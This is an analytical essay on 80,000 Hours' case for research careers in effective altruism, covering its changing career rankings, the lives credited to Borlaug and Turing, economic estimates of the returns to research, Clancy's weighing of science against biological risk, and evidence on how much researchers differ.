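# Research careers in effective altruism and the arguments for and against them

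## What the advice says and how it has changed

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out which actions help others most, and take them. Benjamin Todd helped to start it in Oxford in 2011, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, and he cofounded 80,000 Hours, the charity that gave the movement's career advice its usual form. The charity is named after the number of hours in a 40-year career, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. It publishes career reviews, runs a podcast and a job board, and offers free one-to-one advice. Citing a survey of the movement, 80,000 Hours reports that more people have entered effective altruism through the charity than through any other organisation.

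The charity has long rated research careers highly in its advice. A research career is paid work that mainly produces new knowledge or methods, whether at a university, company, nonprofit or government body. The charity thinks such work can be the best use of a working life for people who would be good at it. That judgement depends on several estimates, which use ideas from economics and career planning.

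### The ideas behind the estimates

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person does the work and what would have happened otherwise. *Which careers help the most people?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, gives the example of a bystander at a road accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The patient survives with permanent spinal damage, but would have recovered fully if the paramedics had treated them. The bystander directly saved a life, but the counterfactual impact was an injury. The charity applies the same test to famous careers. For the end of smallpox, it gives more credit to Viktor Zhdanov, who lobbied for the World Health Organization to start its eradication programme, than to Donald Henderson, who ran it, because the programme would probably have succeeded without Henderson.

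*Marginal value* is what one more person or dollar adds, as opposed to the average contribution of those already there. Almost everyone knows that breast cancer is a problem, so another awareness campaign would add little, however much the earlier ones achieved. Another skilled researcher working on treatments would probably add more.

*Neglectedness* is how few people and how little money a problem receives relative to its importance. In *AI safety technical research*, the charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people in 2022 were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning dangers on the scale of human extinction. It considered this very few for a problem of that size.

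*Personal fit* is how well a person would do in a kind of work compared with others who might do it. The American suffragist Susan B. Anthony, for example, hated writing. She organised events and built up the movement's membership, while her colleague Elizabeth Cady Stanton wrote the books and edited the newsletter.

*Career capital* means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective. Someone who wants to campaign on AI policy but has no relevant experience could first spend a year on a legislator's staff. The charity 80,000 Hours suggests this route in its 2026 review *AI safety advocacy*.

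The career guide multiplies such factors together. If one problem is 100 times as pressing as another, and one career lets a person contribute ten times as much to solving it, the guide calculates 1,000 times the impact. This is why the charity puts so much effort into comparing problems and careers. Multiplying also carries an error in any one factor through in full, so an estimate of neglectedness that is ten times too high makes the estimated impact ten times too high.

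### The case for research

80,000 Hours' *Research skills* contains the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the claim that many of the people who did the most good in history were researchers, among them Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding wheat, and Alan Turing, who broke wartime codes and helped to invent the computer. Only about 0.1% of people are academics, and about 2.5% of GDP goes to research and development. If so small a group produces a large share of progress, its average member contributes a great deal. The charity concedes that this average has probably fallen, because the world has nearly 25 times as many researchers as in 1930 and each new idea takes more effort to find than the last. A person choosing a career also needs to know how much one additional researcher would contribute, which the average doesn't show.

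The next part of the argument is that markets underpay for ideas, because their benefits often arrive decades later and patents usually cannot protect them. Turing, for example, earned nothing from the computer. A person who cares more about social good than about profit can therefore find valuable questions that profit-seekers have neglected. That seems right, but governments and universities fund research partly for this reason, so plenty of people may still be working on a question that profit-seekers have neglected.

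Others can also use a new idea at almost no cost, and later discoveries build on it. One of the guide's examples is David Nalin's work on oral rehydration therapy, a treatment for diarrhoea that is little more than water with salt and sugar. The therapy helped to save millions of lives. The charity adds that people do not adopt every discovery.

It then argues that the problems it considers most pressing are short of researchers. Biologists could identify the worst pandemic risks and develop better vaccines, computer scientists could design safer AI systems, and economists and philosophers could compare the world's problems. The charity admits that it is not sure why research turns up so often among its favoured solutions. It suggests that research may suit a strategy of making many bets in the hope that a few succeed enormously, or that a preference for neglected problems may lead to young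 fields, in which nobody yet knows what works. If the second explanation is correct, the need for research should shrink as a field matures and starts to need people who can carry out its best ideas.

Finally, the best researchers achieve far more than the average one, so someone with unusually good fit can expect to do far more good than average. The guide gives two rules of thumb based on this. Someone who might be in the top quarter of researchers on a topic relevant to a pressing problem should regard research as probably one of their best options. Someone who might be in the top few percent of any academic field should seriously consider research even without knowing what the work will be good for. Both rules assume that people can judge their own standing early enough to act on it.

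The charity also says that research can build career capital for other work, though how much depends on the field. A quantitative researcher can move into policy, effective nonprofits or well-paid jobs in finance, while an academic historian has fewer options.

Effective Altruism Concepts, the movement's own site of short explanations, has a much briefer version of the argument. It says that some of the people with the highest impact, Turing and Borlaug again, were researchers, and that research has a significant influence on economic growth. It adds that very few people do research, so the average researcher contributes a lot, and that the best contribute much more than the median. The entry doesn't mention that markets underpay researchers, that ideas spread easily, or that pressing problems have too few researchers. The remaining argument is mostly about the past and exceptional people,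 so it offers little guidance to a student of ordinary promise.

### How the rankings moved

80,000 Hours first became well known for *earning to give*, which it introduced in 2011, rather than for research. A person who earns to give takes a better-paid job than they otherwise would and donates much of the extra money. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* contrasts this with working directly on a problem. In the career guide's example, which uses salaries from 2012, a software engineer at Google earning $250,000 could donate half, enough to pay roughly two nonprofit chief executives $65,000 each, and live on the remaining $125,000. Newspapers covered the idea, and many people still believe it is the charity's top recommendation, but the charity now describes it as a baseline that most of its readers can improve on.

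The change was visible by 2018, when 80,000 Hours published a new list of five career types that began with "Research in relevant areas" and ended with "Otherwise, earn to give". The charity also named ten "priority paths", very competitive careers that it thought could do an especially large amount of good. AI policy and strategy came first and AI safety technical research second. The others included grantmaking, research into global priorities, research on biological risks and, in ninth place, earning to give through quantitative trading. Earning to give had therefore become less prominent in the advice well before its best-known practitioner, Sam Bankman-Fried, was found to have built his fortune on fraud. Jeff Kaufman, the Google engineer whom the charity has long used as its example of earning to give, later changed course too. After ten years of earning to give, he joined a project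 that monitors wastewater for new pandemics, because he judged that it needed talent more than money.

Technical safety research rose to the top of 80,000 Hours' career ranking at some point after 2018. In August 2024, *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* moved AI governance and policy to first and technical research to second. Several of the reasons concerned opportunities in governance. The number of jobs was rising fast, governments looked readier to act than a few years earlier, and the field was still less developed than technical research. People with technical training had found uses for it in policy, such as designing tests for dangerous capabilities or rules about the computing power that AI systems need, and many had already moved into policy work. AI companies had begun to resist regulation, so regulation plausibly needed more advocates.

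The remaining reasons concerned the limits of technical work. A breakthrough in safety does little good unless companies use it consistently, and policy may get them to do so. Strategic decisions about AI development might also give researchers more time to finish their safety work. Governance also matters for dangers other than AI systems with the wrong aims, such as deliberate misuse, stable totalitarianism and the possible suffering of digital minds. The charity thought it plausible, "though highly uncertain", that these dangers make up most of what could go wrong.

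These are judgements about where the openings are. The charity did not offer any measure of what either kind of work had achieved, and the openings can close, since every technical person who moves into governance makes it a little less neglected. The charity still called technical safety research extremely valuable and easily the best option for many people, and governance has its own researchers, so the swap was not a verdict against research in general. When the charity first recommended governance, a job in the field largely meant studying new ideas. By 2024 there were export controls, international summits and a European AI Act to work on, which is roughly what one would expect if young fields need research first and other kinds of work later.

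In 2025 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought it plausible that companies would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all intellectual work better than people, by 2030. It wanted to influence the outcome before laws and norms settled. Its older material on other subjects would stay online, but it would do little or no new research on careers outside AI. One reader replied that the charity should launch the AI work under a separate name and keep updating its broad advice, since specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics would matter even if transformative AI were five years away. The staff answered that they had to decide what to do with the people and website they already had, and that the website did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. They accepted that other areas would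 become more neglected as a result. By the charity's own reasoning, that makes work in those areas more valuable, but much of its advice on careers in fields such as global health research is getting old.

By September 2025, the charity 80,000 Hours was ranking eleven career paths by expected impact, assuming equal personal fit for each. Governance was first, technical safety research second, and global priorities research last. Earning to give had dropped into an unranked group of further options. The charity warned that the best jobs in a lower-ranked path will often be better than most jobs in a higher-ranked one, so the ranking is only a rough guide to any particular job offer.

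Outsiders cannot easily check how the charity arrives at such a ranking. According to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a post on the movement's forum, the charity says that it regularly surveys subject experts and general advisers "who share our values", and that for some important questions one member of staff gathers opinions and settles the official position. This is a reasonable way to collect informed judgement but a poor way to discover errors that the people consulted share.

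The 2026 lists present options without ranking them. In June, the 80,000 Hours website showed eight AI-focused paths, starting with governance and technical research and ending with advocacy. Another 80,000 Hours list from the same year omits advocacy but includes global priorities research, which the June list lacks. By August, the 80,000 Hours index included separate reviews of technical governance, AI policy and strategy research, and AI policy jobs in the US government. Anyone who follows the 2024 advice and chooses governance therefore still has to choose between research and other work.

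Todd's book *80,000 Hours*, which Penguin Random House published in May 2026, keeps the older and broader approach. Publishers Weekly's review notes that it revises a career guide he self-published in 2016. The book does not ask readers to choose any particular cause. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), a host of the podcast run by his charity, also called 80,000 Hours, Todd described futures ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline. The charity focuses more on AI than the book does. It has nearly doubled in size since mid-2025 and now describes its purpose as helping people to work on pressing problems, "especially mitigating risks from advanced AI".

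The charity ranks careers and also labels each review. It labels technical safety research "Recommended", which means that the career may be the best way for a well-suited person to have a social impact. It labels advocacy, the work of persuading decision makers or the public to act, "Sometimes recommended", which means that it will be the best option for some people if their fit is especially good. Because both labels depend on fit, they differ less than their wording suggests. Technical research has the stronger label, but the charity describes its review of that career as a medium-depth investigation and its review of advocacy as an in-depth one.

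### Two meanings of "direct"

The word "direct" is used inconsistently in effective altruism, which complicates comparisons between research and other work. "Direct work" usually means working on a problem oneself instead of donating to it or recruiting others, and research counts as direct. *Building the field of AI safety*, a piece on recruiting and training people for the field, describes jobs in research and policy as the "more direct roles". But the career guide separates research from direct impact in its example of a teacher, who could help students (direct impact) or develop new teaching techniques (research).

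In the choice between research and action, *direct action* means non-research work that tries to change decisions or events directly, such as advocacy, campaigning, government work or founding an organisation. This is narrower than what the movement usually calls direct work, which can include research. A safety researcher at an AI company, for example, does direct work but not direct action. A claim that effective altruists favour direct work therefore does not mean that they favour campaigning over research.

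Whether their preference for research is sound depends on matters that the charity has mostly settled by judgement:

- How much good has research done as a whole, counting the work that came to nothing?
- How widely do researchers differ, and can anyone tell early in a career who will be among the best?
- What does one more researcher add, if someone else would have taken the post?
- Do findings change what governments and companies do?
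- Can safety research cause harm, for example by helping companies to build more powerful systems?
- Would the same person achieve more in AI safety through advocacy?
- Will someone who starts training now finish before AI systems can do the work?
- How should one person, with particular talents and particular offers, put the answers together?

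## What research as a whole has been worth

Effective altruists cite Norman Borlaug and Alan Turing more often than any other researchers, usually with an estimate of how many lives each saved. The estimates differ widely, which shows how hard it is to value even a famous discovery.

### Two famous cases

Borlaug's short, disease-resistant wheat saved "tens of millions" of lives, according to Effective Altruism Concepts, which takes the figure from *Doing Good Better*, a 2015 book by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. The charity 80,000 Hours reports that wheat production in India and Pakistan almost doubled between 1965 and 1970, and puts the number of lives saved at up to a billion, more than ten times MacAskill's figure.

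The charity's figure of a billion lives comes from an archived web page cited in a footnote. The quoted sentence is about "Green Revolution technology", meaning the high-yielding crops, fertiliser and irrigation that spread through poorer countries from the 1960s. Borlaug's wheat was only one part of that. Shortly after he died in 2009, History News Network's *Norman Borlaug's Complicated Legacy* pointed out that magazine writers who claimed "billions" of lives cited no data. It traced the claim to forecasts from the 1960s. Those forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without him, because governments could have bought more grain abroad and other breeders could have improved the crops.

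People have repeated the billion figure anyway. The Week's obituary *Norman Borlaug* repeated it, and World Food Program USA's *American Hunger Heroes* calls it "no exaggeration". The story also appears in an episode of *The West Wing*, described in Genetic Literacy Project's *Reexamining the agricultural 'Green Revolution'* (2019), in which a fictional African president praises the man who raised India's wheat crop from 11 million to 60 million tons a year. A writer for the economics site Econlib admires Borlaug but thinks the figure "seems to be an exaggeration".

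Borlaug also had a lot of help. In 1944 he joined a team that the Rockefeller Foundation had assembled at the Mexican government's request, as The Week recounts. The genes that made his wheat short came from a Japanese variety, by way of an American breeder. According to History News Network, Borlaug knew that no one scientist could claim all the credit.

The estimates for Turing involve more steps. 80,000 Hours reasons that his codebreaking machines may have let the Allies invade France a year earlier and that, because the war was killing 10 million people a year, he may have saved about 10 million lives. The BBC article it relies on is more cautious, saying that the landings could "perhaps" have come a year or more later and crediting "Turing and his group".

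In 2012 the philosopher Jack Copeland, who has written widely on Turing, estimated that 14 to 21 million lives were saved. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' summary of his article, he assumed that the war would have lasted two to three more years if nobody had broken the U-boats' Enigma cipher. That works out at 7 million deaths a year, whereas 80,000 Hours assumes 10 million. His total is higher only because he assumes a longer war. Combining the two sets of assumptions gives a range from 7 million lives, for one extra year at Copeland's death rate, to 30 million, for three extra years at the charity's rate.

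Both calculations assume the killing would have continued at a steady rate throughout the delay. But the Soviet army was already advancing from the east in 1944, and the United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. Many of the deaths were in Asia, where landings in France mattered less. As for Turing's share, Polish mathematicians had broken earlier versions of Enigma before the war, and thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

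Even a hundredth of the credit for saving 10 million lives would be 100,000 lives, far more than almost anyone saves in a career, so Borlaug and Turing remain examples of extraordinary impact whichever figure is right. But we can't infer the value of research in general from such famous successes. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) describes the same problem in economists' case studies. Zvi Griliches found that each dollar spent on developing hybrid corn in the United States returned about $7, but that research succeeded. Economists seldom study research that failed, although failure is common. They also seldom estimate the returns to electricity or the laser, whose effects are too widespread to trace, so it isn't clear whether case studies overstate or understate the return to research as a whole.

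### Would the ideas have come anyway?

How much a discoverer contributed also depends on who else was close to the same discovery. In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a long list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a society has the knowledge a discovery requires, somebody will probably make it. Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, went further in the 1960s and argued that multiple discovery is the normal case. He thought many discoveries appear to have a single author only because other researchers gave up when they learned that someone had published first.

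80,000 Hours cites Turing's 1936 paper as the origin of the modern computer, but the American logician Alonzo Church proved its main result independently and published slightly earlier. Both showed that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement of formal logic, whether it is provable. In the same year, Emil Post described an abstract machine much like Turing's. The theorem would therefore have appeared in 1936 without Turing. But Church worked with a notation for functions, while Turing described one machine that could carry out any computation if given the right instructions, which is much closer to a computer. A list of simultaneous discoveries can therefore count two results as the same even when they differ in the respect that later mattered most.

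The lists also cannot show how many ideas would never have occurred to anyone but the person who had them, because they record only ideas that several people had.

If someone else would have made a discovery later, the discoverer's contribution is the time gained. If a new treatment saves a million lives a year and another laboratory would have found it three years later, the first laboratory's counterfactual impact is 3 million lives, however long the treatment stays in use. The value of the time gained varies. The world would probably have lost little if the theory of computation had arrived a year late, but a way to read U-boat messages would have been useless by 1946. Turing's codebreaking is therefore better evidence of what one researcher can add than his invention of the computer, even though the computer changed the world far more.

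### Why markets pay for too little research

If discoveries tend to come once enough people are looking for them, the number of people paid to look matters. 80,000 Hours argues that economics helps explain why markets alone would pay for too few.

Only one farmer can sow a given bag of seed, but any number can use a better method of breeding wheat. Economists call goods like the breeding method *non-rival*. Charging for a non-rival good shuts out people who could have used it without depriving anyone else, but giving it away leaves the inventor unpaid. As a compromise, a patent lets an inventor exclude others for a limited time. Patents do not cover mathematical theorems or laws of nature, and competitors can often learn from a patented product and make something slightly different.

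Delay weakens patents further. Jones and Summers cite an estimate that academic research takes 20 years to raise productivity in the relevant industry. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, so even if the law allowed a patent on a basic finding, the patent would expire at about the time the finding began to raise productivity.

Inventions also benefit people other than the inventor. Rival manufacturers copy a better memory chip, and the firms that buy computers gain more from them than they pay. Later researchers benefit too. For example, the biotechnology industry depends on a way of copying genes that came from research on bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs.

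Markets can also pay for too much research of some kinds. A firm that learns to make a machine slightly more cheaply than its competitors may take over the whole market, although society gains only the small saving. Simultaneous discovery can also be wasteful, because several teams pay to reach the same result. The case that markets undersupply research is strongest for basic research and for problems that mainly affect those who cannot pay, a group in which 80,000 Hours includes poorer people, future generations and animals. It is weaker for product development, which makes up 63% of recent US research spending.

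### The return on all research

To avoid picking winners, Jones and Summers compare what a whole economy spends on research and development with everything it gains. Their formula is:

benefit-cost ratio = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ (research spending ÷ GDP)

They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. Every later innovation arrives a year late. US income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, so in each future year people are 1.8% poorer than they would have been. If a benefit loses 5% of its value for each year people have to wait for it (a 5% discount rate), a permanent loss of 1.8% is worth 0.018 ÷ 0.05, or 36% of one year's income. The country also saves a year of research spending, which is 2.7% of its income. Dividing 0.36 by 0.027 gives 13.3, so the average dollar of research produces about $13 of benefits.

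The discount rate matters a great deal. The ratio is 67 at a discount rate of 1% and 6.7 at a rate of 10%.

The main advantage of this method is that it includes the cost of failed projects and duplicated work. But it relies on the assumption that all growth in income per person comes from research, and comes immediately. Jones and Summers relax each part of that assumption in turn, with these results.

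| Assumption | Benefit per $1 of cost |
|---|---|
| All growth comes from research, with no delay | $13.3 |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Research gets credit for two-thirds of growth, and extra capital for the rest | $8.9 |
| Firms' net investment counts as part of the cost | $5.3 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker counts as part of the cost | $4.0 |

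The 6.5-year delay is an average. Jones and Summers assume that product development pays off after three years, applied research after six and basic research after 20, and they weight these delays by US spending on each. They then discount the benefit by 5% for every year of delay, so a benefit that takes 20 years to arrive counts for 37% of its original value.

The corrections for capital are made because a new chip design does nothing until someone builds the chips and installs the computers. If growth needs that investment as well as the research, the cost of growth rises from 2.7% of GDP to as much as 9%, and the return comes from research and investment together.

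Some growth may need neither research nor investment, because workers find better ways of doing their jobs. At one Swedish ironworks, productivity rose for years with no apparent investment. If half of all growth came about this way, every figure in the table would halve, and the lowest would be $2.

Other causes of growth could matter even more. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that about half of US growth per person since the 1950s came from temporary sources, such as longer schooling and a larger share of people working. Clancy therefore attributes only 1% annual growth to scientific and technological progress. Using 1% instead of 1.8% in the formula reduces the ratio from 13.3 to 7.4.

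There are also reasons to think that 13 is too low. Official statistics miss many improvements in the quality of goods, GDP leaves out most of the value of living longer, and people in other countries benefit from American research. Jones and Summers conclude that a conservative estimate of the average return is about $5 for each dollar spent, and that reasonable allowances for inflation and health can raise it to $10 or $20. The claim that research as a whole has repaid its cost seems well supported, since the ratio stays above one even after several pessimistic corrections. The exact multiple is much less certain, because the method assumes, rather than measures, how much growth depends on research.

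### What more research would add

All these figures are averages. Deciding whether to expand research or to join it requires the marginal return, and using the average instead is a common error. Jones and Summers estimate the marginal return with a model of how ideas accumulate. The return depends on how much discoveries increase when more people work at the same time, and on whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Nobody has measured either effect well, so Jones and Summers try a range of values consistent with actual US growth. They get a marginal return of $3.7 to $11.4 per dollar, compared with the average of $13.3. In the worst case, doubling research effort raises the output of new ideas by only 17%.

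Those marginal figures start from the uncorrected average, and the worst case keeps 28% of it. Applying the same 28% to the lowest average in the table, $4.0, gives about $1.1. This combination is deliberately harsh and leaves out the benefits to health and to other countries, but it shows that extra research could do little better than break even while the average return stayed high.

Jones and Summers give two reasons to expect something better. First, studies of firms and industries find large returns when research spending rises somewhat, which is direct evidence about the value of additional spending. Second, if nobody can tell in advance which projects will succeed, the last project funded should be about as good as the typical one. They cite a study of a leading venture capital firm, whose partners' first impressions of start-ups barely predicted the eventual returns. This second argument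 is less reassuring about people than about projects, because if universities and companies can pick out the better researchers, those they hire last will be worse than average. Even a high return on additional research doesn't show what one person adds by taking a post that someone else would have filled.

The evidence that discoveries now take more research effort comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Its best-known example, which 80,000 Hours quotes, is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of components on a computer chip to double about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper also reports falling research productivity in other industries.

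The fall in research productivity is more discouraging when the benefits are measured in well-being than in dollars. A 1% improvement is worth more dollars in a larger economy, so the dollar value of a researcher's work can stay steady while the percentage improvement shrinks. This is why falling productivity does not lower the ratio that Jones and Summers calculate. The United States employs many more researchers than it used to, but it spends a fairly steady share of its income on research and gets fairly steady growth in return. But an extra dollar means less to a richer person. If well-being depends on percentage changes in income, as Clancy assumes, a 1% rise does each person no more good than it did 50 years ago, and only population growth offsets some of the fall in productivity. On that view, a typical researcher today does less good than one in Turing's time, even if the economic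 return on research has barely changed.

### When science also creates dangers

Growth figures also leave out the harm that discoveries can do. Clancy wrote his report to weigh the benefits of science against the danger that it will soon let small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was 80,000 Hours' largest funder in 2023.

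He too imagines stopping work for a year, but only in science rather than in all research and development. He estimates that technology-driven growth would eventually slow from 1% to 0.75% for one year, and that progress in health would fall about seven months behind. In his summary, he estimates that the average dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, though in his closing discussion he prefers about 60. Neither number is comparable with Jones and Summers's 13, because he measures well-being and they counted dollars of US income.

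Clancy's figure depends heavily on his assumptions about population growth and how long past trends will hold. In a simpler version of his model, a pause in science lowers population growth forever, and the return is 331. Clancy prefers the lower figure because demographers expect the world's population to level off. He also assumes that the benefits take 74 years to arrive, because science takes 20 years to become technology in the richest countries and the technology takes 54 more to reach the average person. In his model, there is a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends no longer help to predict anything. His forecast therefore has only about a 22% chance of still applying when the benefits arrive. At 5% a year the chance would be about 2%, so anyone who expects drastic change soon should put much less weight on his estimate.

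To estimate the dangers, Clancy used forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting shorter-term events. The forecasts he used came from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity specialists. In his preferred model, faster science stops being worthwhile if the new technology kills an additional 0.13% of people each year, somewhat more than the share who died because of covid-19 in 2021. The superforecasters' answers imply a rate of 0.002%, and the specialists' about 0.04%. At the specialists' rate, the return on science is still high, though it drops from 69 to 48.

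Including the risk of human extinction changes the answer, because extinction would also destroy everything that future people might have had. The specialists' estimate of this risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. If the specialists are right, science today does net harm on average if the future beyond Clancy's forecasts is worth more than about 95 years of the world's present well-being. If the superforecasters are right, the threshold is about 19,000 years.

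Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Those who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. He puts the chance that the specialists are right at one in four. Even if they are right, he thinks it as likely as not that the dangerous discoveries already exist, in which case slowing science would be too late to help. He also gives even odds that faster science would bring defences soon enough to reduce the danger. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

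He admits that these are personal judgements, and that a 6% chance could still decide the matter if the loss were large enough. He declines to do that calculation because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. That is defensible, but for the many effective altruists who believe the long-run future matters enormously, it leaves open whether ordinary science does more good than harm.

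Someone choosing a career can work on vaccines or outbreak detection instead of ordinary science. How much this helps depends on whether safe and dangerous knowledge can be kept apart. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, doubted in 1955 that they could be, because he thought useful and harmful techniques lie too close together in every field. Clancy's estimate does not settle the matter for AI, because his model leaves out AI risk. He excluded it because he was valuing academic science, and companies drive most progress in AI.

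## How much researchers differ and how far it can be predicted

80,000 Hours advises people who might be unusually good researchers to take research very seriously. This advice assumes that a small number of researchers produce much of the value, and that people can tell beforehand, at least roughly, who those researchers will be. The second assumption matters because if research worked like a lottery, where a few tickets win nearly all the money but every ticket has the same chance, a brilliant student could expect to achieve no more than an ordinary one.

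### How unequal the results are

Effective altruists call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when a few very large values make up much of the total. 80,000 Hours begins its case that research is heavy-tailed with how often papers are cited. In the analysis it uses, about 47% of papers had no citations, more than 80% had ten or fewer, and the top 0.1% had more than 1,000. *Should you go into research?*, the 80,000 Hours article, attributes these figures to a 1998 study by Redner.

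Later counts of uncited papers are much lower than 47%. Van Noorden found that up to 21% of papers from 1900 to 2015 in the Web of Science database had no citations, according to Dementia Researcher. Discover puts the share at 20% for papers published in 1980 and 0.3% for papers by Nobel prizewinners. *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices* (2025) calls the belief that most academic articles are never cited an urban legend spread by careless referencing. An uncited paper can also be useful. Discover mentions one that nobody cited because it showed that a line of research led nowhere.

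These figures describe papers, and the same scientist may write both famous papers and ignored ones. *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, covers people instead. It compares fields by the share of the total that belongs to the top 1% of people. Some of its figures come from curves fitted to the data rather than from direct counts.

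| What is measured | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Value of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator | over 80% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, among its more-cited authors | 26% |
| World income in 2005 | 21% |
| Citations to scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers by the same scientists | 4.0% |
| Output of cooks and others in jobs of medium complexity | 3.7% |
| Output of mail carriers and others in simple jobs | 3.0% |

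Outcomes differ far less among scientists with long careers than among start-ups. The number of papers these scientists write is hardly more concentrated than the output of cooks, but their citations are more unequal. The top tenth receive 34% of all the group's citations, which is on average 4.6 times as many per person as the other nine-tenths receive.

The Cambridge geneticist John Todd also thinks researchers differ widely. He told 80,000 Hours that one good person can do the work of five. He would rather have such a person than an extra £500,000 a year, though he would prefer £5 million to the person. This is only one opinion, but it does not depend on citations.

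### Shockley's eight abilities

Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, studied the staff of national laboratories, university departments and other research units, and found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reports that in a typical set of Shockley's data, covering four years, more than a third of the staff published nothing and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers.

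The figure of fifty comes from comparing the most productive people with some of the least productive, not with the average. Some of those who published nothing may have had jobs in which nobody expected them to publish.

Shockley found that productivity followed a *log-normal* distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A bell curve tends to appear when many independent influences add up, and a log-normal distribution when they multiply. Shockley therefore suggested that publishing a paper takes eight abilities, and that a person's output is the product of all of them:

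- thinking of a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write it up
- writing adequately
- making use of criticism
- having the determination to submit the paper
- persisting with changes to it

Suppose someone is 50% better than average at each of eight abilities. If output depends on the product of these abilities, this person's output is 1.5⁸, or about 26 times the average. If it depends on their sum, with equal weights, it is (8 × 1.5) ÷ 8, or 1.5 times the average. The difference between the two results is smaller when the person's advantage in each ability is smaller.

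| Advantage in each ability | Output if abilities multiply | Output if abilities add up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times average | 1.1 times average |
| 20% | 4.3 times average | 1.2 times average |
| 50% | 25.6 times average | 1.5 times average |

A weakness also matters more when abilities multiply. Someone who is average in seven abilities but half as good as the average researcher at writing would produce half the average output, compared with 94% if the abilities added up.

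A researcher with 26 times the average output would be extremely rare. If one person in ten is 50% above average in any given ability, and the abilities are unrelated, only one person in 100 million is that good at all eight. The abilities are probably somewhat correlated, which would make such people less rare. Correlation would also raise the average output, so they would produce less than 26 times the average.

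Nobody has shown that the eight abilities multiply. Daniel and Todd point out that Shockley listed them in a section headed "Speculations on the origin of the log-normal distribution". He suggested another explanation, that people differ slightly in how many ideas they can consider at once. Four ideas make six pairs and eight ideas make 28, so a small difference in this capacity could produce a large difference in discoveries. Psychologists have debated whether traits such as intelligence and motivation add up or multiply in ordinary jobs. Daniel and Todd cite a recent review that favours adding, though they doubt that it tells us much about science.

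Even if abilities multiply, output need not be very unequal. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, the post that presented Daniel and Todd's review on the movement's forum, simulated several cases. Multiplying two abilities that vary as much as IQ scores gave the top 1% of people only 1.6% of total output. Eight such abilities would give them about 3%, no more than the share from the top 1% of mail carriers. The scale of IQ scores is arbitrary, so these numbers only illustrate that the result depends on how widely people differ in each ability. Nobody has measured that for Shockley's eight.

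### Why a predictor may miss the big successes

Suppose that output is talent multiplied by luck, and that we can measure talent but not luck. Our best prediction is then:

predicted output = talent × average luck

Average luck is the same for everyone, so the predictions are exactly as unequal as talent. If talent varies modestly and luck varies enormously, actual results will be very unequal even though predicted results differ only modestly. For example, people who buy more lottery tickets win more on average, but their predicted winnings differ only as much as the number of tickets they buy.

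In a heavy-tailed field, a career adviser therefore needs to know how much more success a factor predicts, not just that it correlates with success.

### What Olympiad scores predict

The best-known evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who solve six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, and recorded their doctorates in mathematics and their mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. It compared people from the same country who competed in the same year.

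Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. 80,000 Hours gives 4.5% for citations, from the 2018 working paper. Ten extra points, nearly one standard deviation, therefore predict about 29% more publications and 52% more citations, or 55% with the older figure. That difference is useful but far smaller than the 26-fold difference in Shockley's example. Even a perfect score of 42 predicts only about six times as many citations as a score of zero, and a 26-fold difference would take more than 75 points.

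Talent probably matters more than this comparison suggests. All the contestants were among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so the comparison is between excellent students and even better ones. Daniel and Todd cite a study in which people who had scored in the top 0.01% for verbal or mathematical ability before they were 13 had achieved at least as much by the age of 40, on average, as people in the top 1% had by 50. The percentages also describe typical results, and Olympiad scores seem to predict exceptional ones better. Among people with a doctorate in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in the subject, as graduates of the ten best programmes. But only about ten contestants, or 0.2% of the total, won one, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

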